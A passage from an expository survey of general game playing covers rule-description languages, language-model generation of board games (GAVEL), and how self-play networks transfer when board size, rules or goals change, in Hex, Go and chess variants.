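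*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) describes rules as a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by permitted steps. The system is typically 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii and can express any finite turn-based game, including games with chance and hidden information. *PuzzleJAX* (2025) uses graphics processors to run games written in PuzzleScript, a popular language for tile-based puzzle games. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) automatically translates existing game simulators, including a Pokémon battle simulator of more than 100,000 lines.

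### A catalogue of game concepts

To choose or generate test games, a researcher needs a way to measure how similar two games are. Individual ludemes are a poor guide, because `hop` alone doesn't show whether a piece captures what it hops over. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) therefore catalogues 428 higher-level properties, such as hexagonal cells, hop captures, the number of players and the average length of a game. Some are yes-or-no properties and others are numbers. Ludii identifies many of them directly from a game's description. For example, it identifies a hop capture by looking for a hop move with a removal effect inside it.

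Ludii has to play the game to measure other concepts. In Havannah, players win by forming a loop or by connecting certain parts of the board's edge. Loops decided 73% of games played with random moves, but the share could be quite different among skilled players.

*Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) used 499 concepts to compare all 1,059 games then in the library. It scaled each concept from 0 to 1 and tried two measures of distance. Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between two games' concept values, divides by the number of concepts and takes the square root. Cosine distance compares the proportions among each game's values and ignores their overall size.

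Cosine and Euclidean distance often give different results. Tenjiku Shogi and Chex, two complicated relatives of chess, are 0.14 apart by cosine distance and 0.38 by Euclidean distance. A magic-square puzzle and rock-paper-scissors are farther apart by cosine distance (0.44) than by Euclidean distance (0.30). Stephenson and colleagues conclude that neither measure is better in general.

Neither measure shows how much a player must change its play. Suppose the misère rule flipped four yes-or-no concepts of Hex and left the other 495 unchanged. The Euclidean distance would be √(4/499), or about 0.09, so the games would count as very similar even though a winning move in one is a losing move in the other.

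### Ludi and Yavalath

Browne's earlier program Ludi, built between 2006 and 2009, evolved new board games. It combined ludemes from a set of about 200 into new rules and scored the resulting games on features of play such as balance between the players and unpredictability. According to Ludii's website, this work produced the first computer-generated games to be published.

The best known is Yavalath. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses unless the same move also makes four. Players can therefore force each other's moves. If X has two neighbouring pieces, then a gap, then a third piece in the same line, X threatens to fill the gap and win. O has to fill it first, and loses if doing so completes three in a row for O.

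Ludi was slow, and most games that Browne wanted to add required new program code. Ludii, its successor, is about 100 times faster.

### GAVEL

GAVEL ("Games via Evolution and Language Models") evolves games written in Ludii's language. Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model to make plausible changes to rules. They took 574 games from the library, replaced the names of games and pieces with neutral labels, and repeatedly cut out one bracketed expression, such as the size of the board. The model, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, learned to fill the gap from the text on either side.

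The researchers kept 14 other games out of this training, including Hex, Reversi and Yavalath, and used them as the starting population. GAVEL stores its games in a grid of 1,600 cells, where a game's position depends on its Ludii concepts. It then repeats this loop 500 times:

1. Pick three games from the grid.
2. In each, cut out three expressions, one at a time, and have the model write a replacement.
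3. Discard duplicates and score the remaining games.
4. Place each new game in its cell if the cell is empty or the new game scores higher than the one there.

Games thus compete only with similar games, which stops one successful design from taking over the whole population.

Scoring begins with cheap tests. A game gets −3 if its description doesn't compile and −2 if nobody can play it. Random players then play 100 games. The score is −1 if one side wins far more often than the other or if fewer than half of all positions offer a choice of moves. Games that pass go to tree-search players, who play ten games against each other with a quarter of a second per move. GAVEL measures six things on a scale from 0 to 1:

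- balance, or how evenly the players win;
- decisiveness, the share of games that aren't draws;
- completion, the share of games that reach an end;
- agency, the share of turns with more than one legal move;
- coverage, the share of the board that pieces occupy at some point;
- strategic depth, the share of ten further games that a tree-search player wins against a random one.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the six, so a single low value reduces it sharply. A game with five values of 0.9 and one of 0.1 scores 0.39, while its ordinary average would be 0.77.

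Todd and colleagues compared GAVEL with two methods that made the same number of attempts but didn't evolve their results. One used GAVEL's trained model and the other used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many cells ended up with a game scoring above 0.5, averaged over three runs.

| Method | All cells | Cells with no existing Ludii game |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 106.7 | 21.7 |
| Same model, no evolution | 83.0 | 11.3 |
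| GPT-4o, no evolution | 80.7 | 15.3 |

The differences are statistically significant in the middle column but not in the last, so it remains unclear whether evolution helped GAVEL reach unexplored kinds of games.

Expert players tried some of the high-scoring games and singled out a few. YavaGo lengthens Yavalath's winning line to five pieces and its losing line to four, and adds Go's rule for capturing surrounded pieces. Havabu is based on Havannah but forbids players from placing a piece next to the previous move, a restriction also found in Tabu Y, another Ludii game. Both games are now in the Ludii library.

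### Arcade games and newly written mechanics

Board-game languages are a poor fit for games in which objects move and collide in real time. The Video Game Description Language, introduced in 2013, covers simple arcade games. It defines the types of objects, what happens when two of them touch, and when the game ends. In this fragment, the effect after the arrow applies to the first object named:

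```
InteractionSet
  avatar wall   > stepBack        # walls block the player
  coin   avatar > killSprite      # touching a coin removes it
  avatar ghost  > killSprite      # ghosts are deadly
TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=coin   limit=0 win=True
  SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
```

The map is in a separate file, so a researcher can make a level shift without changing the rules. Making walls deadly would be a rule shift, and changing the first `win=True` to `win=False` would be a goal shift. The General Video Game AI framework, a long-running testbed for agents, uses this language. Researchers have also generated rules for arcade games in the language, first with evolutionary algorithms and more recently with language models.

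A generator that uses such a language can only combine effects the language already has. *Mortar* (2026) instead has a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write new game mechanics as program code. It stores the mechanics in a grid sorted by type and complexity and evaluates them by the games they help form. The benchmark gg-bench, covered in a later section, also has a language model write its games.

### How new are the new rules?

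Generated rules are arguably new only in a weak sense. Browne called the games Ludi generated "recombination games", and YavaGo and Havabu each combine a known game with a rule from another. An agent may cope with such games simply because it already knows the parts.

Some of GAVEL's figures support the objection. When Todd and colleagues tested 300 replacements in the 14 starting games, about half reproduced the original text exactly, and only 43% both changed the game and compiled. Some of those changes have no effect on play. For example, the model might add dice that no rule uses.

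One run of GAVEL produced 185 new variations. Of these, 62 fell in grid cells that no Ludii game occupies, and 29 of those 62 also met the minimum standard of quality. This is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because the grid reduces 510 concepts to two dimensions, which capture only about 28% of the variation between games. The grid is also mostly empty. In one of similar size, the 574 training games filled just 215 cells, so a game can fall in an unoccupied cell and still closely resemble a game in a neighboring one. Even dice that a game includes but never uses might move it to a new cell.

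Staying close to known games also helps make generated games playable. In a preliminary test with Ludax, its developers built 100 games by choosing rules at random from the grammar. Only 4% were playable, and none passed a quality test similar to GAVEL's. When the developers gave the language model GPT-OSS-120B the grammar and some example games, 95% of its games were playable and 83% passed. The developers didn't measure how much these games differed from the examples.

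The quality filter narrows the range of games further. GAVEL's search players treat any game as a draw after 50 moves per player, which counts against long games. Games also score higher for strategic depth when tree search easily beats random play. Games chosen this way will tend to suit agents that use tree search, and may make those agents look more general than they are.

People also recombine features of games they have seen when they invent new ones. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), participants saw some simple games and then invented their own. Of those who had seen a game where a player moves two pieces per turn, 18% invented a game with multiple moves per turn, compared with 3% of the others. Only about 11% used a board larger than any they had seen.

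Researchers can also collect unfamiliar games that already exist instead of inventing new ones. Li and colleagues took the rules for their 360 games from Wikipedia and had a language model turn them into code. The games included card games, dice races and Achi, an alignment game from Ghana. The researchers checked that related games differed in their rules, for example in the number of players. Such games are new to a search program that has never run them, but a language model may have been trained on text about them.

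## Do networks trained by self-play still play well when the rules change?

Networks trained by self-play often keep much of their skill when only the board size changes. But when researchers reversed the winning condition of Hex, the trained networks lost every game. Both results come from the transfer study by Soemers and colleagues, which covered 39 variants of nine board games in Ludii and several other games.

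### Moving a network to another game

Many game-playing networks end in layers that fit only one board size. Soemers and colleagues used fully convolutional networks instead. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter, here 3×3 cells, across the whole board, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the board's size. The policy output is also a grid, with a score for each cell and type of move. To estimate who will win, the network condenses each grid into summary numbers, such as an average over all cells. Every Hex network had 222,464 weights, whether it played on a 7×7 or a 19×19 board.

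Transferring a network between games with different pieces or moves also requires matching the channels described in the previous section. The procedure pairs pieces that have the same name in both games. It pairs any other new piece with the original piece whose rules need the fewest edits to match the new piece's. In games where pieces move, 49 channels group moves by how far the piece travels across and up the board. If a channel in the new game has no counterpart, its weights start at zero for a zero-shot test and at the usual starting values for fine-tuning.

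The researchers trained one network per variant for 20 hours on eight graphics cards and 80 processor cores. They then tested each transferred network in 300 games against a baseline, the network trained on the target game. Both players used tree search with 800 simulations per move. A score of 50% means the transferred network did as well as the baseline. Some scores include half-points, which implies that a draw counts as half a win.

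In a second test, the transferred network trained for another 20 hours on the target game before playing the same baseline. If it still scores below 50%, researchers call this negative transfer, because the earlier training seems to have done harm. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) applies a looser standard to zero-shot play, where any score well above 0% arguably counts as some success.

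### Larger boards and undertrained opponents

The Hex network trained on an 11×11 board won all 300 of its zero-shot games on a 13×13 board, while the network trained on 13×13 won none on 11×11. The imbalance was similar in Breakthrough, where the 8×8 network won 77% of its games on a 10×10 board and the 10×10 network won 0.33% on an 8×8 board.

These results partly reflect weak opponents. On a larger board, the network and the game software both take longer per move, and games tend to last for more moves, so the large-board baselines completed fewer rounds of training in their 20 hours. In Hex, even the 7×7 network beat the 13×13 baseline in 77% of games and the 19×19 baseline in 92%. The 100% result shows that the 11×11 network's skill carried over well enough to beat a poorly trained opponent, but not that it played 13×13 Hex as well as it played 11×11.

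Matches between networks trained on boards of similar size were sometimes closer. In Yavalath, the network trained on a board with seven cells per side scored 53% on the next larger board, and the larger board's network scored 48% on the smaller one.

### Transfer between different games

Most networks failed when they were transferred to a different game without further training. Soemers and colleagues tried all 30 transfers among six games about completing lines, and 27 scored below 5%. The other three were transfers to Connect6, whose 19×19 board is by far the largest in the group. The best, from Gomoku (five in a row), scored 37%.

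The most impressive zero-shot result was in shogi. A network trained on Minishogi, a version with a 5×5 board and fewer types of piece, scored 97% against the network trained on full shogi. But the full-shogi network was probably very weak after 20 hours, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece and doesn't let players return captured pieces to the board, scored 53% against it.

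After fine-tuning, the transferred networks usually did at least as well as the baseline, and the Gomoku network reached 95% at Connect6. But each fine-tuned network had trained for 40 hours in total, and the baseline for only 20. The scores therefore show whether earlier practice on another game helped, but not whether 20 more hours on the target game would have helped more.

The clearest negative transfer was from Diagonal Hex to Hex. In Diagonal Hex, two cells are connected if they don't touch but a single grid edge joins a corner of one to a corner of the other. The network trained on 13×13 Diagonal Hex lost every game of 13×13 Hex, even after fine-tuning. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of connection may be too different for training on one to help with the other. They also note that ties are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value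 network's initial predictions may be badly wrong.

The fine-tuning results also seem to vary a lot from run to run. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning between games after resizing the transferred networks to the usual size for the target game. Networks for Hex and Diagonal Hex already had the same number of weights, so for this pair the second set of runs appears to repeat the first. The 11×11 Diagonal Hex network scored 6% at 11×11 Hex in the first set and 42% in the second. The 13×13 result was 0% both times.

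### Hex and Misère Hex

Misère Hex, in which completing a chain loses, is the study's clearest example of a changed goal. The 11×11 version has the same board, pieces and legal moves as ordinary Hex, so the researchers could copy every weight without guessing which channels matched.

The table shows scores on the 11×11 board for networks trained on ordinary Hex. Their opponent is the baseline trained on the version of the game being played.

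| Network's original board | Hex, zero-shot | Hex, fine-tuned | Misère Hex, zero-shot | Misère Hex, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 14.67% | 81.33% | 0% | 56.67% |
| 9×9 | 56.33% | 73.00% | 0% | 93.67% |
| 11×11 | – | – | 0% | 98.33% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 40.00% | 0% | 57.33% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 44.67% | 0% | 3.33% |

None of the Hex networks won a zero-shot game of Misère Hex. The Misère network also lost every zero-shot game of ordinary Hex, on all five board sizes.

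A goal shift can look much less damaging when the old and new goals overlap. In Broken Line, players try to complete diagonal lines, and two of the game's variants differ only in whether a line of five or a line of six wins. Networks trained on one variant and tested on the other scored 50% and 47% without further training. Every line of six contains a line of five, so a player who blocks all fives also blocks all sixes. Many of these games may have been draws, like the games between the perfect tic-tac-toe players in the first section, who block each other under either rule. The scores therefore don't show whether the networks adopted the new goal.

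### Why search did not correct the old goal

The search uses the rules of the target game, so in principle the Hex agent could have discovered that a chain now loses.

On an 11×11 board, however, a chain needs at least 11 pieces, so nobody can complete one before the 21st move. Early in the game, few if any of the 800 simulations get that far, and the rest rely on value estimates learned in ordinary Hex, as in the chess example in the first section. The search therefore tends to favour moves that help build a chain. It can detect the danger only near the end of the game, when the agent may have few moves left that don't complete a chain.

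Flipping the sign of the value estimate, so that good positions become bad ones, works for finished boards but not reliably for unfinished ones. The value of an unfinished position depends on how both players will continue, and their best moves change as well. This problem occurs even on a 2×2 board.

```
a   b
  c   d
```

X connects the top row to the bottom row, and O connects the left side (a and c) to the right side (b and d). All the cells touch each other except a and d. X moves first.

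In ordinary Hex, X wins by starting at b, because b touches both c and d and O can block only one of them. In Misère Hex, starting at b loses, because O takes a and X then has to complete a chain at c or d. X should start at a instead. Only c would then complete a chain for X, so whatever O does, X can safely take b or d next. O then has to take the last cell, which completes O's chain.

X therefore wins both games with best play, so the empty board is worth +1 to X in each. Flipping the sign would wrongly give −1 for Misère Hex. The policy network would also be wrong, because the winning first moves are b and c in ordinary Hex but a and d in Misère Hex.

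The general reason is that each player chooses the best move for itself. If u is X's payoff in ordinary Hex, the value of a position with X to move is

V = max min max … u,

where X picks each maximum and O each minimum. The correct misère value replaces u with −u:

V′ = max min max … (−u) = −(min max min … u).

Flipping the sign of V gives −(max min max … u) instead. This is the result of a misère game in which both players still play the best moves for ordinary Hex.

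### The old goal or a loss of skill?

As in the misère tic-tac-toe example, a network could score 0% at Misère Hex because it skilfully pursued the old goal or because it lost its skill. The 19×19 network showed such a loss of skill in ordinary Hex, where its goal was still correct, by losing every zero-shot game on the four smaller boards.

There is some indirect evidence that the old goal was at work. The baseline for 19×19 Hex was weak, as its losses to the 7×7 network show. Soemers and colleagues tested it against three networks that had trained on 11×11 boards:

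| Game the network had learned | Zero-shot score at 19×19 Hex |
|---|---|
| Hex | 100% |
| Diagonal Hex | 28% |
| Misère Hex | 0% |

The Diagonal Hex network scored more than a quarter of the points against this opponent even though it had learned a different kind of connection. The Misère network lost all 300 games, as expected if it was still avoiding chains. But a random player might also have lost them all, and the study didn't test one. It also didn't examine how the transferred agents lost. An agent that skilfully pursued the old goal in Misère Hex should complete its chain much sooner than a random player would, and game records could show whether it did.

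### What survived further training

After 20 hours of fine-tuning on Misère Hex, the 11×11 Hex network beat the Misère baseline in 98.33% of games. The baseline had also trained on Misère Hex for 20 hours, so the difference must come from the earlier training on Hex or from chance variation between runs.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to be enough. The Diagonal Hex networks had the same amount of earlier training, but after fine-tuning they scored between 1% and 53% at Misère Hex. The Hex network probably reused what it had learned about how pieces connect, since a player needs to recognize connections both to build a chain and to avoid one. Soemers and colleagues didn't look inside the networks to check this explanation.

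Fine-tuning can change the goal while keeping such knowledge, because self-play under the misère rule trains the value estimates on game outcomes under that rule. The layers that detect connections may need little change.

Soemers and colleagues also tried something close to McEwan and Thielscher's proposal, resetting the final layers of both the policy and value outputs before fine-tuning. Few results changed much. At Misère Hex, the 7×7 network's score rose from 57% to 87%, while the 11×11 network's fell from 98% to 93%.

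The 19×19 Hex network scored 3.33% at Misère Hex after fine-tuning, and 0.67% when the researchers reset its final layers. Its poor original training can't fully explain these scores, because the same amount of fine-tuning brought it to 45% at ordinary 11×11 Hex. The researchers don't explain the failure.

Training on Misère Hex also gave no comparable advantage at ordinary Hex. The fine-tuned Misère network scored 45% on the 11×11 board, slightly worse than a network trained from scratch.

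### Giving the network the rules

*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, argues that game descriptions contain information that could make zero-shot transfer possible. Its method uses the descriptions to match pieces and moves, but doesn't give the network information about how to win. If a network received that information as an additional input and trained on many versions of the rules, it could learn to play differently depending on the input.

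The Go program KataGo still plays well when the rules change. In Go, players place stones to surround and occupy as much of the board as possible, and the player with more points wins. White receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5, to compensate for moving second. Changing komi shifts the goal slightly. Suppose Black finishes with 184 points on the board and White with 177. Black wins by half a point if komi is 6.5, but White wins by half a point if it is 7.5.

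Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo's network receives the rules. Besides the board, it takes ten numbers as input:

- five show which of the last five moves were passes;
- one gives komi divided by 15, from the current player's point of view;
- two identify the ko rule, which limits repeated positions;
- one shows whether a player may make a move that removes their own stones, known as suicide;
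- one shows whether komi and the board size combine to an odd or even total.

A layer of the network turns the numbers that describe the rules into adjustments, which it adds at every cell of the board. The same arrangement of stones can therefore lead to different moves and value estimates under different rules.

Using this information helps the network during self-play because the settings vary between games. KataGo picks the ko and suicide rules at random for each game. For most of the main training run, half of the games used a 19×19 board and the rest used sizes from 9×9 to 18×18. Komi usually came from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, but in 5% of games the standard deviation was 10, so a network that ignored komi would misjudge many close games.

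KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point of the board and the final score difference. Wu added these predictions to speed up learning, and without them training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. They may make it easier to adapt to a new komi, because a player who can predict the margin only needs to compare it with a different threshold.

Training under varied rules didn't prevent KataGo from playing strongly. After 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics cards, it beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games when both used the same number of simulations. Wu thought the randomization very likely had only a limited effect on strength. But the reported matches all used 19×19 boards, and the tests against other programs used a komi of 7.5, so they don't measure how well KataGo adapts to other rules.

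*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that in later versions of KataGo, the network's inputs also cover different scoring systems and a tax on groups of stones. The paper's attacks beat KataGo under the rules most common in its training, so training on many rule sets didn't remove serious weaknesses even under those rules.

According to KataGo's website, volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games to the current run since 2020, and the project switched to transformer networks, the type used in language models, in August 2026. One network still handles many board sizes and rules.

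### Outside the training range

KataGo's inputs can describe some games far outside its training. Since 2025 the software has supported boards up to 50×50, but according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" when the board is 30 or more cells wide. A volunteer fine-tuned a network on large boards for months, and it now wins almost every game against the official networks at those sizes.

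The failure is sometimes milder. An experimental Go network was trained only on boards up to 15×15, including long rectangles such as 6×15. Its developers describe it as weak on 19×19 boards by the standards of Go programs, but perhaps still very strong compared with human amateurs.

Fine-tuning a network on one version of a game can also make it play worse on others. Another KataGo network had several months of extra training on 9×9 positions alone. It became one of the strongest networks at that size, but the developers warn that it will no longer evaluate positions on other board sizes accurately.

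Kill-all Go combines a new starting position with a much larger change of goal. Black starts with 17 to 20 stones, or with stones along the whole edge of the board, and tries to keep every point. White wins by making a single group that Black can't capture. Under normal scoring, this is like playing with a komi near 360, since the board has 361 points. KataGo can take that number as input, but it is far outside the range used in training. A developer fine-tuned a network for the game and also modified the program's code.

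KataGo's training therefore shows that one network can learn to pursue a range of related goals when it receives the current goal as input. It doesn't show how a network would handle goals that those inputs can't express. For example, the inputs can't represent a misère rule, under which the player with fewer points wins, so the network can't detect that rule even though the search could apply it to finished games.

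### Writing a network from the rules

Two papers from November 2026 try to build a network for a new game from its rules, without training. One of them, *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, starts from a document containing the game's rules, the network's input and output format, and a finished tic-tac-toe network as an example. The resulting networks choose moves without search.

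In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) asked language models to write the weights of neural networks that play 20 unpublished puzzle-like video games. The models received each game's source code and feedback on their first attempts, but not the levels used for testing. Each network had about 57,000 weights and had to play without search or further help.

The four strongest language models produced networks that solved 33–56% of test episodes. When the same models wrote ordinary Python programs to play the games, the programs solved 97–100%. Lehmann also trained the same type of network on the levels the language models had seen, and these networks solved at most 11% of the test episodes. They could learn the test levels when Lehmann included those levels in training, so they did not fail because of their size.

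Trained networks were also much more sensitive to appearance than the written networks. When Lehmann changed the colours, shapes and layouts of familiar levels but kept the mechanics the same, the trained networks' success fell by 34–79 percentage points, while the written networks' fell by only 1–8 points. The comparison is uneven because the language models could read the rules, while the trained networks saw only a small set of levels. The result still suggests that access to the rules helps a network ignore features that happened to accompany success in training.

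Each of Lehmann's networks plays only one game, and that game's goal is built into the network's weights. If the goal changed, a language model would have to write new weights. The tests changed the levels and their appearance but not the rules.

Further training didn't improve these networks as it had the Hex networks. Lehmann applied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its first update removed most of their success. Random weight changes of the same size did similar damage. Some language models could write weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to those weights was also 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of the networks' success.

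## What do chess variants show about rules, strategy and goals?

Strong programs exist for many chess variants, so researchers can compare a network's moves under altered rules with good moves under those rules. Some studies train a new network for each variant, which shows how much good play depends on the rules. Others take a network trained only on ordinary chess and test it on variants, which shows how much of its skill carries over.

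### A new starting position or a new rule

In Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. The rules are otherwise those of ordinary chess, except for adjustments to castling, a special joint move of king and rook, so Chess960 is essentially a level shift. The documentation of python-chess, a programming library, calls it "orthogonal to all other variants" because a shuffled start can be combined with any set of rules.

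Other variants change the rules themselves. In atomic chess, each capture sets off an explosion that also removes nearby pieces. Antichess changes both the goal and the rules. A player wins by losing all their pieces, must capture whenever they can, and may ignore threats to the king.

### Retraining AlphaZero for nine altered games

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one small rule change. Every network used the same settings and trained for a million steps. Each trained network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

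The researchers used the faster games to estimate what each piece was worth. For a given position, let d list how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent, and let z be the final result (1, 0 or −1). They chose weights w to make

(z − tanh(wᵀd))²

as small as possible on average, then divided each weight by the pawn's. A knight's value is therefore its worth in pawns. For ordinary chess, this gave values close to the traditional 3, 3, 5 and 9.

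The table shows the results for seven of the variants. White's score counts a draw as half a win.

| Game | Rule change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 51.8% |
| No-castling | No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 53.3% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 51.6% |
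| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 52.6% |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 53.0% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 56.8% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 52.8% |

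Pawns that can move in more ways are worth more, so the other pieces are worth less relative to them. A player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material in ordinary chess but gains slightly in Pawn-sideways. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the study, AlphaZero often favoured this trade in Pawn-sideways. An agent that kept its piece values from ordinary chess would refuse the trade and play worse, even though the goal is still checkmate.

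Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated piece values from several years of games people played on the chess server Lichess. The analysis covered ordinary chess, Chess960, atomic chess, Antichess and Horde, and used players' ratings to account for differences in skill.

Torpedo, No-castling, Stalemate=win and a milder form of Torpedo all produced fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds. For each of the four, the estimated probability that the true draw rate was lower than in ordinary chess was at least 99.9% in the fast games and at least 87% in the games with a minute per move. In every variant, draws were more common when AlphaZero had more time per move.

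The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, described how styles of play differed between the variants. Without castling, both kings often stayed exposed and both sides attacked. Play was slower and more strategic in Pawn one square. Pawn-sideways produced patterns that Kramnik found at times quite "alien", because players could rearrange their pawns and no pawn weakness was permanent. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves in that variant.

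Some familiar openings also became much weaker. The Chigorin Defence is a slightly inferior but playable choice for Black in ordinary chess. In a small sample of Pawn-sideways games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won every game as White against it. The researchers saw AlphaZero win by converting a long-term advantage, and they saw no quick tactical refutation.

### A small goal shift

Stalemate=win is the only goal shift among the nine variants. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but their king is not under attack. The variant changes only how that final position is scored.

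Counting stalemate as a win had little effect on the opening. Tomašev and colleagues sampled sequences of opening moves from one game's policy network, p, and calculated the probability that another game's network, q, assigned to them. They then averaged log p(s) − log q(s) over the sampled sequences s, a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Between ordinary chess and Stalemate=win it was 2.59, so a typical sequence from ordinary chess was about e^2.59 ≈ 13 times less likely under the other network. Between ordinary chess and Pawn-sideways it was 24.23, a factor of about 33 billion. The researchers didn't compare two networks trained separately on ordinary chess, so some of the 2.59 may be random variation between training runs.

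Kramnik likewise thought that Stalemate=win mainly affected certain endgames. The weaker side could almost always find another way to defend, and at one minute per move the variant had only 0.8% fewer draws than ordinary chess. Changing a game's goal can therefore leave most good play intact, although in Misère Hex it reverses the value of a winning chain. A network trained on ordinary chess might score well at Stalemate=win without using the new rule.

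Tomašev and colleagues trained each network on the rules it would play by, so their results don't show what happens when a network moves between games. They also assumed that the networks were about equally strong at their respective games, because there were no other strong players to compare them with.

### Features that help in one variant and hurt in another

In *EngineLab* (2026), Gu and Yuan measured how strategy depends on the rules by using much simpler players. Each player judges positions by a chosen set of hand-written features, such as material, king safety and control of the centre. According to Gu's documentation for the *EngineLab* code, the players search a fixed number of moves ahead and give equal weight to all the features they use. They compete in tournaments under seven sets of rules: ordinary chess, Chess960, atomic chess, Antichess, Horde, King of the Hill and Three-check.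 In King of the Hill, a player can also win by moving their king to the centre, and in Three-check, by giving check three times.

Gu and Yuan rated each feature by its Banzhaf power index, the average difference it makes when added to a set of other features. For n features, the standard formula is

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the strength of a player that uses the features in S, and the sum covers every set S without feature i. A positive value means that the feature helps on average, and a negative value means that it hurts.

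Of the 11 features, 6 changed sign between variants, and the top-ranked feature differed in 5 of the 7 variants. Some of this follows from the choice of features. The code includes both material and "negative material", the same quantity with its sign reversed. If both were among the 11, two of the six changes may be the same change counted twice. The indexes also apply to players that search only a short way ahead, and deeper search might make up for a misleading feature.

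Gu and Yuan then had a simple trial-and-error algorithm learn which strategies worked in each variant. In some runs, the algorithm started with what it had learned in another variant, and they tested all 42 ordered pairs of variants five times each. Starting this way helped when the two games were similar but reliably hurt when the earlier variant had an inverted objective, as Antichess does. By contrast, practice at ordinary Hex helped a network learn Misère Hex, which reverses the goal. EngineLab's algorithm seems to carry over only preferences among strategies, and a reversed goal can make those preferences harmful.

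Reading the rules doesn't guarantee that a player will adjust its strategy. Gu and Yuan had GPT-4o, now an old model, read descriptions of the rules and rank the features, and its rankings were barely better than random. Newer language models have trouble too. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested them on positions chosen because the best move in ordinary chess was a blunder in atomic chess. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much value under atomic rules as under ordinary rules.

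### A network that imitates Stockfish

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) tests a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned only ordinary chess, by imitating Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network plays without search and received no information about any other rules.

The training data came from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. The new study's network receives a position as 77 symbols and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. Training minimizes −log P(a | s), where a is Stockfish's choice in position s, so the network learns to give that move a high probability.

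The researchers removed certain positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, such as those where a player has more pieces of one type than at the start. This left about 525 million positions and made the removed kinds out-of-distribution, even though they can occur in ordinary chess.

They also changed how the network picks moves. Ruoss and colleagues had their networks choose only among legal moves, so those networks could never break a rule. The new study takes the most probable of all 1,968 outputs, legal or not. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice among the outputs would be legal less than 2% of the time.

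Their network played much worse than the best network from the earlier study, which reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs. The new network reached 1493 at a similar speed, mostly against programs. It had trained for the same number of steps, but with a sixteenth as many examples per step. Unlike the new one, the stronger network also learned to predict the value of each move.

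### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

The researchers distinguish rule extrapolation from strategy adaptation. A network extrapolates the rules if it makes legal moves in situations unlike those in its training, and it adapts its strategy if those moves are also good.

The network's moves were all legal on the familiar test positions and 96–99.6% legal on most of the unfamiliar sets. On boards crowded with knights and rooks, designed to be extremely unusual, 90.2% were legal. In 1,000 puzzles of a kind removed from training, the network made only four illegal moves. Each moved a pinned piece, one shielding its own king from attack. Since 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, the network usually handled pins correctly.

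These results are good evidence that the network didn't just memorize which moves go with which boards. But even a small error rate adds up over a game. In full games, 99.92% of its moves were legal in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If errors were independent, the chance of making 30 legal moves in a row would be 98%, 82% and 29%.

Nearly all of these tests applied familiar rules to unfamiliar boards. They don't show whether the network could follow a new movement rule, because its only input is the current position. This also causes trouble with the ordinary rule that allows a draw when the same position occurs three times, since the network can't detect when a move will repeat an earlier position. It drew 41% of its fastest ordinary games on Lichess, and the researchers say opponents can easily draw against it by repetition.

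### Good moves on unfamiliar boards

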